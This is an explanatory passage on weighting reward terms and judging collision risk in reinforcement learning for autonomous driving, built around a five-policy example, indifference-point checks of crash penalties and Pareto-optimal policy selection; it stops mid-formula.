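# Trading off reward terms and judging risk in reinforcement learning

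## Reward terms, returns and an example with five policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. The program is the agent, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use the method to control robots, play games, manage water supplies and, mostly in simulators, drive cars.

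Driving shows a difficulty with that single number. A car should reach its destination quickly and smoothly, without hitting anything. To train a driving agent in the usual way, an engineer has to combine these goals into one reward, and someone then has to judge whether the trained agent drives acceptably. The usual measure is an average, which can stay the same or even rise while collisions become more frequent.

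The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor, which is explained below. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include any information from the past that still affects what happens next. For example, a car's state must include its speed as well as its position.

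A policy is a rule for choosing actions; formally, it gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy. An episode is one complete run of the task from start to end, here one trip. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where T is the number of steps. The return is a random quantity, since the same policy on the same road meets different traffic each time. The possible returns of a policy, together with their probabilities, make up its return distribution, and the average of that distribution is the expected return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the expected return as J(π) = E[G], where π is the policy, and point out that one can observe G but never J. What an engineer can do is run many episodes and take the mean of their returns, which is an unbiased estimate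 of J.

Many algorithms shrink later rewards before adding them up. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return becomes

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

which stays finite even for a task that never ends, provided the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. The effect can be large. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a paper on learning to drive from recorded data, uses γ = 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second. At those settings a penalty that falls 20 seconds after a decision has shrunk to 0.99²⁰⁰, about 13% of its nominal size, by the time it counts against that decision. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the designer picks the criterion (undiscounted sum, discounted sum or average reward per step) and that nothing in the decision process itself dictates the choice. Their illustration is an agent that collects gold nuggets of various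 sizes at various distances: whether it goes for a small one nearby or a large one far off depends on γ as well as on the rewards.

### From one reward to a vector of rewards

Published reward functions for driving have many terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, lists terms for safety, goal completion, comfort and rule compliance, including a small bonus for every step without a collision and a penalty for jerky motion. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) sums four terms: distance covered along the lane, speed relative to 80 km/h, a penalty for straying from the lane centre, and a final reward for finishing the route or penalty for crashing or leaving the road. Knox and colleagues would add fuel, vehicle wear and the effects on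 pedestrians and other people outside the car.

Each such component is a reward term, and the number that multiplies it before the addition is its weight. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses three terms, with weights of 0.6 for progress, 40 for collisions and 1 for lane following. These weights balance the scales of the terms, and their meaning depends on each term's units, so a weight of 40 does not mean that collisions count 40 times as much as lane following.

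An engineer can also leave the terms unadded. The reward at each step is then a vector with one entry per term, and the return and the expected return become vectors too. Apart from this change the decision process stays as it was, and researchers call it a multi-objective Markov decision process. If V₁, V₂ and so on are the expected returns on the separate terms, the weighted sum is

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

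and it makes no difference whether one applies the weights at every step or only to the totals at the end. Multiplying by a constant and adding can change places, and so can multiplying by a constant and averaging over episodes. Recording the terms separately therefore loses nothing. The single number can always be worked out later, whereas nobody can recover the terms from the single number.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give an example of the information lost when rewards are combined into a single number. A household robot has smashed a vase, and its owner asks why it did not swerve. If the robot learned only a single value, it can only answer that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. If it learned a separate value for each objective, it could answer that swerving would have saved the vase but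 raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then dispute the estimate for the dog or say that a slight bump would have been acceptable.

Any two policies can be ranked or tied when their returns are single numbers. Two vector returns may have no order, because each can be higher on a different objective. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) defines a weaker comparison, in which one policy dominates another if its expected return is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A car that covers 8 units of distance per trip with a 1% chance of collision therefore dominates one that covers 7 units with a 2% chance, and it has the higher weighted sum for any choice of positive weights.

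A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy dominates it. The objective values of all Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto front, along which improving one objective worsens at least one other.

### Five driving policies

Suppose an engineer has five finished policies for the same car and the same kind of trip. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Policy | Progress per trip | Probability of a collision per trip |
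|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 5% |
| Brisk | 8.8 | 3% |
| Medium | 8 | 1% |
| Cautious | 6 | 0.1% |
| Parked | 0 | 0% |

The Parked policy never leaves its space, so it is perfectly safe but useless. A method for choosing between policies should be able to handle this case. None of the five policies dominates another, because each step down the table reduces both progress and risk.

The return of one trip is

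G = P − cK

where P is the progress of the policy, K is 1 if the trip contains a collision and 0 if it does not, and c is the collision penalty. In vector form the two entries are P and −K, with the minus sign so that more is better on both, and the weights are 1 and c. Hayes and colleagues scale weights so that they sum to one, which here would give 1/(1 + c) and c/(1 + c). The ranking of policies stays the same, because only the ratio between the weights affects it.

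With p for the collision probability, a trip returns P with probability 1 − p and P − c with probability p. The expected return is therefore

E[G] = (1 − p)P + p(P − c) = P − cp

Suppose the collision penalty c is 100, a figure chosen only for illustration. Under the Medium policy, on average 99 trips in 100 return 8 and one returns −92, so the expected return is 7, even though no single trip returns 7. The next step, before ranking the five policies, is to consider what a particular c implies about how much avoiding a collision is worth.

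The example simplifies three things. The car makes the same progress on every trip under a given policy, although real trips vary with traffic. Each trip has at most one collision, although a real trip can have more, so the average number of collisions per trip equals the collision rate, the share of trips with a collision. Finally, the car keeps its progress when it crashes.

Published rewards often treat that last point differently. In *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models* the crash penalty comes at the end of the episode, so the car keeps the distance it has covered and forgoes the rest. *Beyond Policy Support* is harsher. It scores driving in stretches of 32 steps, and if a stretch contains a collision, or a departure from the drivable area of more than half a metre, the return of the whole stretch is −5, whatever the car had achieved until then. Applied to the trips in the table, such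 a rule would give an expected return of

(1 − p)P − 5p = P − p(P + 5)

Fast would then lose 15 units in a crash and Cautious only 11, because Fast has more progress to lose. In the running example, every policy loses exactly c in a crash. This keeps the formulas short, but the results do not carry over unchanged to a reward that cancels progress.

### Three reasons why results vary

The table gives the true collision probabilities of five particular policies. Engineers who train real systems don't have such a table. They have test results, which vary for three reasons that call for different remedies.

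One source of variation is chance within an episode. Fast completes 19 out of 20 trips without a collision and crashes on the other, even though the policy is the same throughout. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) lists causes of this randomness, including random starting positions, unpredictable environment dynamics, and noise in the agent's observations or in the outcomes of its actions. Because this variation comes from the policy and its environment, further testing measures it more precisely but does not reduce it.

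Training runs differ as well. A training run is one complete training of a policy from one random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices during training. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) explain that runs differ because the neural network starts from random values and each agent then sees its own stream of data, partly as a result of its own actions. They trained 1,000 agents with the same algorithm, DQN, on Mountain Car, a small test problem. The mean return was about −425, but the typical agent scored about −450 and a minority about −250, so the mean described neither group. An engineer who retrained Medium with a new seed might likewise get a car that crashes on 2% of trips.

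The third reason is that tests are short. Suppose each car makes 100 test trips. Cautious has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰, about 90%, of finishing them without a collision. For Medium the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, even though its true collision rate is ten times as high. A clean record over 100 trips is therefore weak evidence that a car is Cautious rather than Medium. More testing does help here. The standard error of Medium's measured collision rate, which is its typical distance from the true rate, is about one percentage point after 100 trips, as large as the rate itself. After 10,000 trips it is about a tenth of a point.

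Patterson and colleagues make the same distinction between spread and uncertainty for training runs. As the number of runs grows, the standard deviation across runs approaches its true value, while the width of a confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards zero. The interval can therefore be narrow even when the agents perform very differently. It can also be narrow by chance. On PuddleWorld, another test problem, about 5% of their DQN agents did very badly, so a sample of ten agents had about a 60% chance of including none of them.

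In practice the three are mixed together. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a low-cost robot arm that learns from demonstrations rather than rewards, had to separate them after the fact, because a saved policy did not score the same twice and different seeds gave different policies. For one model, SmolVLA, trained on 200 demonstrations, the arm failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 episodes, depending on the seed. Chance variation in testing would rarely produce differences this large (p = 0.001). For another model, ACT, four seeds trained on the same number of demonstrations differed no more than repeated tests of a single policy would. Ten episodes per seed is a very small sample, and the SmolVLA difference is detectable only because it is so large.

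*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) measures separately how much performance varies over time during training, between training runs, and between episodes of a fixed policy. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) builds on that scheme. It measures the spread between runs by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results) and the risk of a finished policy by CVaR (an average over its worst episodes).

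### Training on one quantity and judging by another

An algorithm may maximise a different return from the one used to judge its results. Discounting is the simplest example. Patterson and colleagues observe that many algorithms discount rewards even when the task ends naturally and the designer cares about the undiscounted total. In such cases, they advise treating the discount as a setting of the agent and reporting the undiscounted return.

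Reward shaping adds rewards that hint at good behaviour to the true reward, which measures outcomes. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 used shaping, for example by rewarding the car for keeping to the lane centre or not changing lanes. These extra rewards help an agent that would otherwise learn little from a rare crash or a distant arrival, but they can also encourage the wrong behaviour. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Worse, shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and the designer then sees only the faster learning. Some shaping methods are proven to leave the best policies unchanged. With other methods, designers can guard against these problems by defining the true reward separately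 and reporting returns both with and without shaping. Knox and colleagues add that the true return should, if possible, be the main measure of success.

In the driving example, the engineer may therefore train with a lane-centre term, γ = 0.99 and whatever collision penalty makes learning go well. A rising training curve shows only that the discounted sum of rewards has risen, perhaps because the car keeps closer to the middle of the lane. To find out whether the car has become better at its job, the engineer has to run the finished policy and record progress and collisions separately for every trip, without discounting.

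## Checking what the weights say about collisions

At a collision penalty of c = 100, Medium has an expected return of 7 and Fast one of 5, so ranking by the average favours the safer car. At c = 50 the two policies tie:

Fast: 10 − 50 × 0.05 = 7.5

Medium: 8 − 50 × 0.01 = 7.5

Yet Fast crashes five times as often as Medium, and at c = 45 it even scores higher, 7.75 against 7.55. Over 1,000 trips, Fast covers 10,000 units of progress and has about 50 collisions, while Medium covers 8,000 and has about 10. The 40 extra collisions subtract 1,800 points, but the extra progress adds 2,000. If a car drifted from Medium's behaviour to Fast's during training, the training curve would rise by 0.2 while the collision rate went from 1% to 5%.

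Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, report a milder case from nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic. Their planner, BIBeR, ranks a set of candidate paths for the car and revises the ranking in rounds. The first round raised the overall score from 61.9 to 89.9, mainly because the progress score rose from 47.0 to 86.7. The collision-avoidance score fell from 99.3 to 98.0 in that round and was 98.9 after ten rounds. This may well be a good trade, since a car that hardly moves is of little use, but readers need the separate scores to judge it.

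### The spread of returns

Fast and Medium have the same average return at c = 50, but Fast's returns vary more. When progress is fixed and a trip has at most one collision, the variance of the return is c²p(1 − p). Its square root, the standard deviation, is 10.9 for Fast and 5.0 for Medium.

On real trips progress varies too, and the variance of a weighted sum then includes a covariance:

Var(w₁X₁ + w₂X₂) = w₁²Var(X₁) + w₂²Var(X₂) + 2w₁w₂Cov(X₁, X₂)

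X₁ and X₂ are the totals of two reward terms over an episode. Their covariance is positive if they tend to be high in the same episodes, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. With more than two terms, the variance of the total reward includes a variance for each term and a covariance for each pair.

Suppose that Fast crashes halfway and so covers only 5 units on a crash trip. Trips with collisions then also make less progress, so the covariance between the progress and safety terms is positive, and the standard deviation of the return rises from 10.9 to 12.0. Suppose instead that another car hurries on half its trips, covering 12 units with a 9% chance of a collision, and drives slowly on the others, covering 8 units with a 1% chance. On average it makes as much progress as Fast originally did and crashes as often. Its progress varies more, but its return has a standard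 deviation of only 10.7, slightly below Fast's original 10.9, because the hurried trips earn more for progress but also crash more often, and these effects partly cancel in the sum. The total can therefore vary little even when its terms vary widely. The standard deviation also treats unusually good trips like unusually bad ones, which is one reason for using the tail measures described later.

### Why a rare penalty carries little weight

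A term's contribution to the average is its size multiplied by its frequency. If a Fast trip takes 200 steps, each step earns 0.05 for progress. The collision penalty of 50 is then a thousand times as large as one progress reward, but Fast collects 4,000 progress rewards, worth 200 points in total, for every collision.

Only the differences between policies matter for the ranking. Fast makes 2 more units of progress per trip than Medium, but its collision risk is 4 percentage points higher. If c is the collision penalty, the two policies have equal expected reward when 0.04c = 2, so c = 50. With any smaller penalty, Fast ranks above Medium despite crashing more often.

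In a test of ten trips, Fast has a 60% chance of having no collisions. If it has none, its mean return is 10, which is higher than Medium's maximum possible return.

Some published rewards are far more lopsided. Knox and colleagues list the terms of a reward for city driving that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published in 2019. A car moving at 5 metres per second earns 5 points every tenth of a second, and a collision subtracts 10, so about a fifth of a second of driving offsets the penalty. The crash also ends the episode, so the agent loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. With such a reward, that loss gives the agent more reason to avoid a collision than the penalty does.

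### The indifference-point test

An engineer can check a reward before any training by comparing driving with staying parked. This requires the returns of three trips: one where the car never moves, one that succeeds and one that ends in a crash. For Fast at c = 50, these returns are 0, 10 and −40.

The parked trip should return more than the crash trip, and here it does (0 versus −40). At c = 5, the crash trip would return 5, so a certain collision would score higher than not driving.

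If the order is right, the engineer then replaces the certain crash with a gamble. The car sets out and crashes with probability q, and otherwise succeeds. At the indifference point, the gamble has the same expected return as staying parked:

G(parked) = (1 − q) × G(success) + q × G(crash)

Solving for q gives

q = (G(success) − G(parked)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

For Fast at c = 50, this is 10/50, or 20%. A car that covered 10 units per trip and crashed on 19% of its trips would still score higher than a parked one. The engineer can ask whether the people affected would accept one crash in five trips, which is easier to answer than whether 50 is a sensible penalty.

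| Collision penalty c | Return of a crash trip with progress 10 | Crash probability at the indifference point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | None: a certain crash scores above parking |
| 50 | −40 | 20% |
| 200 | −190 | 5% |
| 1,000 | −990 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −9,990 | 0.1% |

According to utility theory, if someone ranks three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst should be exactly as good to them as the middle one. Knox and colleagues turned this into a test of reward functions. They recommend choosing a middle outcome that the agent can achieve with certainty, usually by doing nothing.

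An indifference point shows how often a car could crash and still score higher under the reward than a car that stays at home. It does not predict how often a trained car will crash, since a good driver may crash far less often.

Many rewards penalise time, so a car that stays parked can score below zero. In a 2018 reward by Isele and colleagues for crossing intersections, success earns 1 point, a collision subtracts 10 and every step of a fifth of a second subtracts 0.01. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit loses 1 point. If we ignore the small time penalties when the car goes, the indifference point is a collision probability of 2/11, or 18%. In scenes where objects block the car's view, the limit is 60 seconds, so waiting loses 3 points and the indifference point doubles to 36%. The reward therefore favours going at a higher collision risk when the car sees less, even though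 the collision penalty is the same.

### An audit of published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied these tests in their review of 19 publications. They examined 10 in detail, all published between 2017 and 2020. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, stopping conditions and step length, so the reviewers wrote to the authors for missing information. They were able to estimate returns for nine of the ten. For the trip that ends in a crash, they assumed that the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and they left out discounting.

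Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash trip a higher return than the parked one. For the other two, the reviewers converted the indifference point into kilometres per collision:

kilometres per collision = (s / (1 − s) + 0.5) × length of a trip

Here s is the probability of success at the indifference point, so s / (1 − s) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip that ends in the crash. In their worked example, a crash returns −10, parking −5 and success 10, so s = 0.25, or one success for every three crashes. If a full trip is 1 km, the car drives 0.33 km on successful trips and 0.5 km on the crash trip, or 0.83 km per collision.

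If a reward pays one point per unit of distance and nothing for parking, the collision penalty equals the break-even distance between collisions. For example, if Fast crashes halfway at c = 50, the crash trip returns −45, s is 45/55 and the car completes 4.5 successful trips per crash. Adding the half trip gives 5 trip lengths, or 50 units of distance. If one unit is a kilometre, a penalty of 50 therefore means that driving scores at least as well as parking only if the car averages at least 50 km between collisions.

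The reviewers compared the published rewards with a deliberately low safety benchmark: the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17, multiplied by 37, an estimate of the effect of illegal drunkenness. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The strictest, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, would have scored driving above parking even for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the benchmark. LeTS-Drive deducts 500 points or more per crash, but its trips are only about 40 metres long and a car that stays parked for the full two minutes loses 120 points, so a car can crash very often per kilometre and still score better by driving.

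The comparison is rough because police reports miss minor collisions that a simulator counts, the reviewers had to guess some trip lengths, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where they say real-world standards do not apply. But the gap is a factor of 2,000, so it would still be large even if these estimates were off by a good deal. How a reward ranks a trip with a crash against one spent parked does not depend on crash statistics.

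An obvious objection to demanding larger penalties is that they can prevent learning. A beginner crashes often, so under a large penalty it correctly learns not to drive and never gets the practice it needs to improve. The five policies show the same effect. At c = 10,000, even Cautious has an expected return of 6 − 10 = −4, so Parked ranks first with 0. This ranking is useless as a training signal, but it may be right as a verdict on the finished cars. If the people concerned would accept one crash in a thousand trips only for at least 10 units of progress, none of the four moving cars is good enough.

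Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward should express the acceptable risk, regardless of how well the current policy drives. For training, the engineer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the car improves. A learner that covers 10 units per trip and crashes on 30% of its trips scores higher than a parked car only if the collision weight c is below 33. At a 5% collision rate the limit is 200, and at 0.1% it is 10,000. Because the temporary weights are gone by the end of training, they do not change which policies are best under the true reward. Knox and colleagues leave it to later work to show that agents can learn this way. An engineer can also set a limit on collisions instead of a penalty, as a later section explains.

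Knox and colleagues also asked how researchers had chosen their weights. All eight groups that described the process had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the weights or terms until they liked the result. A reward tuned this way suits the algorithm, training time and test roads used during tuning. It may work less well when the final agent trains for longer, and it favours that algorithm over others in a later comparison. Knox and colleagues accept the practice in two situations. Engineers may freely tune temporary shaping rewards, because these help the agent learn and don't define the task. And if watching an agent changes an engineer's mind about what good driving is, the true reward should change to match.

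### Units and scale

Engineers set the weights by trial and error partly because the terms have different units, and there is no obvious way to convert between metres, collisions and jolts. Changing a unit can also change the reward. If an engineer with a collision penalty of c = 50 starts measuring progress in metres instead of kilometres, every trip earns a thousand times as much for progress, and the penalty has to rise to 50,000 to keep the same ranking of policies.

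The reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage. According to Knox and colleagues, the damage runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, the worst possible collision cancels the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. If the scale ran to 100,000, the same weight would cancel the reward for 2 metres. Neither penalty would discourage many crashes, but the second is 100,000 times as large as the first.

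The length of a time step also affects how much a crash penalty counts relative to other rewards. If the agent receives a reward for speed at every step, halving the step length doubles the total for the same trip, while a penalty applied once per crash stays the same. Longer routes have a similar effect. Some training code also clips each reward to a fixed range. With a range from −1 to 1, a penalty set to 50 in the configuration file becomes 1 during training.

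A common remedy is to divide each term by its largest possible value. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) scales the terms of its driving reward this way to make the weights easier to compare. Progress, for instance, is the distance covered in a step divided by the distance that would be covered at top speed. But this puts only the ranges on the same scale, so a progress term that is close to 1 at every step still adds up to far more than a risk term that is nearly always 0. The top speed also acts as a hidden weight, since doubling it in the formula halves the reward for every metre.

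Another way is to express everything in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest. Governments already do this for deaths. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, a measure of what people will pay for small reductions in risk, at 11.6 million dollars. If a unit of progress were worth one dollar and an average collision cost 10,000 dollars, c would be 10,000. People can dispute both prices, and stating them makes it clear what is in dispute.

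### Driving rewards from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has changed the form of the reward as well as its weights. Abouelazm and colleagues observe that, with few exceptions, the safety term in driving rewards is still a penalty at the moment of impact. In their example, a stationary obstacle blocks the road. A human driver would wait, but if the reward penalizes lack of progress, an agent can incur a smaller total penalty by driving into the obstacle than by waiting. They argue that different weights might prevent this crash but would still give the agent no warning in the steps before an impact.

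They therefore add a risk term that rises as the car gets too close to something, so that the agent often receives a signal about collisions even though collisions are rare. The penalty forms an ellipse around each vehicle or obstacle, close to 1 at the centre and nearly 0 beyond a desired clearance. Part of the penalty uses fixed distances. The rest depends on speed and assumes a worst case in which the car accelerates for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently, while the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can. At 6 metres per second, the desired clearance to a stationary obstacle is just under 10 metres. For crossing traffic, the term uses the time left before a collision.

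The researchers trained agents with DQN in CARLA on seven intersections without traffic lights and tested them on three others. The agents had the same settings except for the reward terms. The table gives the outcomes with half the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles and with the maximum number.

| Terms in the reward | Traffic | Success | Collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and progress | Half | 34.2% | 42.5% | 23.2% |
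| Also driving style and comfort | Half | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| Also risk | Half | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| Rules and progress | Full | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Also driving style and comfort | Full | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| Also risk | Full | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

In full traffic, the terms for style and comfort raised the mean cumulative reward from −1.73 to −1.04 without reducing collisions. The risk term reduced collisions by an average of 21 percentage points across the three traffic densities tested, but it also sent more cars off the road. The combined rate of both failures in full traffic fell from 62.7% to 51.6%, a smaller improvement than the drop in collisions alone.

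The experiment supports adding a warning term, but it does not show what a larger collision penalty would have done, because the researchers kept the other weights fixed. The new reward also does not set a strict standard for deployment. Reaching the goal adds as much reward as a collision at top speed subtracts, so if we count only those two amounts and score parking as zero, the indifference point is a 50% chance of collision.

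*Beyond Policy Support* multiplies most of its reward terms instead of adding them. The reward for a step is the progress made, times a factor each for keeping to the drivable area, lane position, direction, speed, time to collision and comfort, minus extra penalties for near misses and for almost leaving the drivable area. The factors lie between 0.1 and 1, except for comfort, which never falls below 0.5. A weighted sum would let a car make up for a dangerously small gap with more speed, but in the product a factor of 0.1 leaves only a tenth of the progress reward, however fast the car goes. Because no factor reaches zero, the product still rewards the car for moving.

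Even so, the reward would rank a car that drives well and then crashes above one that stays parked. If full progress counts as 1 per step, a faultless stretch of 32 steps returns 27.5 after discounting. A car that drives one such stretch and crashes in the next scores 27.5 − 3.6 = 23.9, against 0 for staying parked. This is probably less serious than it would be for an agent that learns by trial and error, since the method learns from recorded human driving and penalises departures from it. The paper tests how strongly to apply those penalties. It argues for multiplying the reward terms but does not compare the product with a weighted sum of the same terms, so the benefit of multiplying is untested.

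Distelzweig and colleagues varied the weights for progress and comfort and the costs of collisions and near misses in BIBeR, and found that the overall score on a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios changed little. Removing whole terms lowered the score noticeably, most of all when they removed progress. Removing the collision terms hurt performance more in lane changes through dense traffic than in the other scenarios.

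This is consistent with the arithmetic for Fast and Medium. BIBeR uses its reward to choose among 128 paths that a rule-based program has already generated, not to train a policy, and all of those paths follow the road in the right direction and within the speed limit. New weights make a difference only if they put another path first. Likewise, among the five driving policies, raising c from 60 to 200 leaves Medium at the top, while lowering it from 55 to 45 puts Fast there. The researchers also tested only ratios they considered reasonable, never giving comfort more weight than progress, and they judged the outcome by a combined score, which can hide a change in collisions. A learning agent has many more options than 128 sensible paths and may find behaviour that the engineer never considered, so an engineer who trains one should not take BIBeR's stability as reassurance.

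### Checks to run before training

An engineer can do most of these checks on paper. The engineer lists each term with its unit, its usual size per step and the number of times it occurs on a trip, then multiplies the size by the count to get the term's contribution to the return. If a collision changes the expected return less than a slightly smoother ride does, the weights need rechecking. The list also shows double counting, such as one term penalising collisions and another penalising the resulting repair costs.

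Next, the engineer calculates the returns of a few imaginary trips: parked, successful, crashed halfway, and stuck behind an obstacle until time runs out. A trip on which the car drives in circles is also useful, since some rewards count the same stretch of progress repeatedly. The engineer can then use these returns to calculate the indifference point, convert it into kilometres per collision, and show the result to whoever is responsible for the risk.

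The calculation should then be repeated with the discount factor used in training. Suppose a Fast trip lasts 200 steps and the crash comes on the last one. With γ = 0.99 and c = 50, the progress is worth 4.3 points at the start of the trip and the crash subtracts 6.8, so the indifference point rises from 20% to 64%. At least for decisions made early in the trip, the agent therefore trains on a reward that is far more lenient toward crashes than the undiscounted reward.

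If the engineer already has a few policies, such as old versions or simple rule-based drivers, it takes minutes to rank them once with the collision penalty halved and once with it doubled. If the ranking changes, the exact weight matters, and the engineer needs a reason for choosing it other than that training went well.

The training code should record every reward term separately for each episode, before weighting, discounting or clipping, along with the number of collisions and the reason the episode ended. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists success rate, collision rate and lane deviation among the most common measures in CARLA studies, and all three can come from such a log. The engineer can also use the log to calculate the covariances and rerank the saved policies under a new penalty without retraining them.

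## Finding Pareto-optimal policies with weighted sums

An engineer can also vary the collision penalty c to search for different policies. Training three cars, at c = 20, c = 100 and c = 1,000, should give three different trade-offs between progress and safety. If each training run finds the best policy for its penalty, all three policies are Pareto-optimal.

Suppose policy A has the highest weighted sum of all available policies, and every weight is above zero. If an available policy B dominated A, B would be at least as good as A on every objective and better on at least one. Because every weight is positive, B would then have a higher weighted sum than A. This contradicts the choice of A, so no available policy dominates it.

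The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to decision processes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), states it for any class of policies, so it covers a list of five finished cars as well as every policy a particular neural network can represent. The result holds only within that class, since a larger network may contain a policy that dominates A.

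Real training usually stops short of the maximum. If a policy's weighted sum is ε below the maximum, another policy may dominate it, but by at most ε in progress or ε/c in collision probability. With c = 50 and ε = 0.5, another car could make the same progress with a collision rate one percentage point lower. For a car like Medium, that would reduce the rate from 1% to almost zero.

The proof fails if a weight is zero. Suppose a sixth car, Reckless, has Fast's progress of 10 but a collision rate of 8%. At c = 0 the two cars tie, so an algorithm may return either, although Fast dominates Reckless. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, with five actions and two rewards. Two of the actions earn 0.8 on the first reward, so they tie when the second reward has zero weight, even though one earns 0.7 on the second and the other only 0.2.

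If a weight is zero, a policy with the top weighted sum is guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy is better on every objective. Reckless is weakly Pareto optimal because no other policy makes more progress. Any positive collision weight breaks its tie with Fast in Fast's favour. If only one policy has the top score, it is still Pareto optimal even with a zero weight. For example, when progress has weight zero, only Parked has the top score, because it is the only one of the five policies that never crashes.

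### Sweeping the collision penalty

Each policy's expected return, P − cp, is a straight line when plotted against c. The best policy changes where two of these lines cross. Medium makes 2 more units of progress than Cautious, but its collision risk is 0.9 percentage points higher, so they tie at c = 2/0.009, or about 222.

| Collision penalty c | Best policy | Its expected return | Its collision rate |
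|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | Fast | 10 − 0.05c | 5% |
| 50 to about 222 | Medium | 8 − 0.01c | 1% |
| About 222 to 6,000 | Cautious | 6 − 0.001c | 0.1% |
| Above 6,000 | Parked | 0 | 0% |

A graph of the best expected return against c therefore has four straight pieces, each flatter than the last. Roijers and colleagues describe the same shape for any weighted sum, where the best value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the weights. The steepness of each piece is the collision rate of the policy that is best there. At c = 50 the graph bends without a break, while the best policy's collision rate drops abruptly from 5% to 1%. Raising c from 49 to 51 lowers the best return only from 7.55 to 7.49, but it changes the best policy from Fast to Medium.

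Training becomes unpredictable near a switch. At c = 48, Fast has the higher expected return, 7.60 against Medium's 7.52, but an error of 0.08 in training is enough to reverse the order. Two training runs with different seeds could therefore produce cars whose collision rates differ by a factor of five. It would take about 80,000 test trips per car for the difference in mean return to reach two standard errors, but only about 140 per car for the difference in collision rate.

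Because the pieces get flatter from left to right, a higher penalty never raises the collision rate of the best policy. The engineer can use this to check training. If a car trained at c = 200 really crashes more often than one trained at c = 100, at least one of the two runs failed to find the best policy for its penalty.

Evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced policies. Suppose the engineer scales the two weights to sum to one and tries 101 collision weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The first 99 select Fast, because even a weight of 0.98 corresponds to c = 49. The weight 0.99 selects Medium, the weight 1 selects Parked, and none selects Cautious.

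Part of the problem is the unit used to count collisions. If the engineer counts them per hundred trips instead of per trip, the best policy changes at weights of about 0.33, 0.69 and 0.98. Eleven weights in steps of 0.1 are then enough to find all four policies. But changing the unit can't produce a policy between Fast and Medium, because the weights only select among the existing policies.

### The shape of the achievable returns

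We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with progress on one axis and safety on the other. If the engineer can also use mixture policies, which pick one of several policies at random before each trip, the points between the original policies become available too. An even mixture of Fast and Medium has the average of their expected returns, which is progress of 9 and a collision rate of 3%. Changing the odds moves the mixture along the straight line between the two policies.

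The mixtures of a finite set of policies fill a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides that contains the straight line between any two of its points. With two objectives, the polytope is a polygon. For the five cars, its corners are Fast, Medium, Cautious and Parked.

A less obvious result is that the car need not remember which policy it drew at the start. A policy that randomises afresh in each state, looking only at that state, can reach the same expected returns. The standard proof counts visits. Let μ(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent is in state s and takes action a, with later visits discounted like later rewards. The expected return on objective i is then

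V_i = Σ μ(s, a) r_i(s, a)

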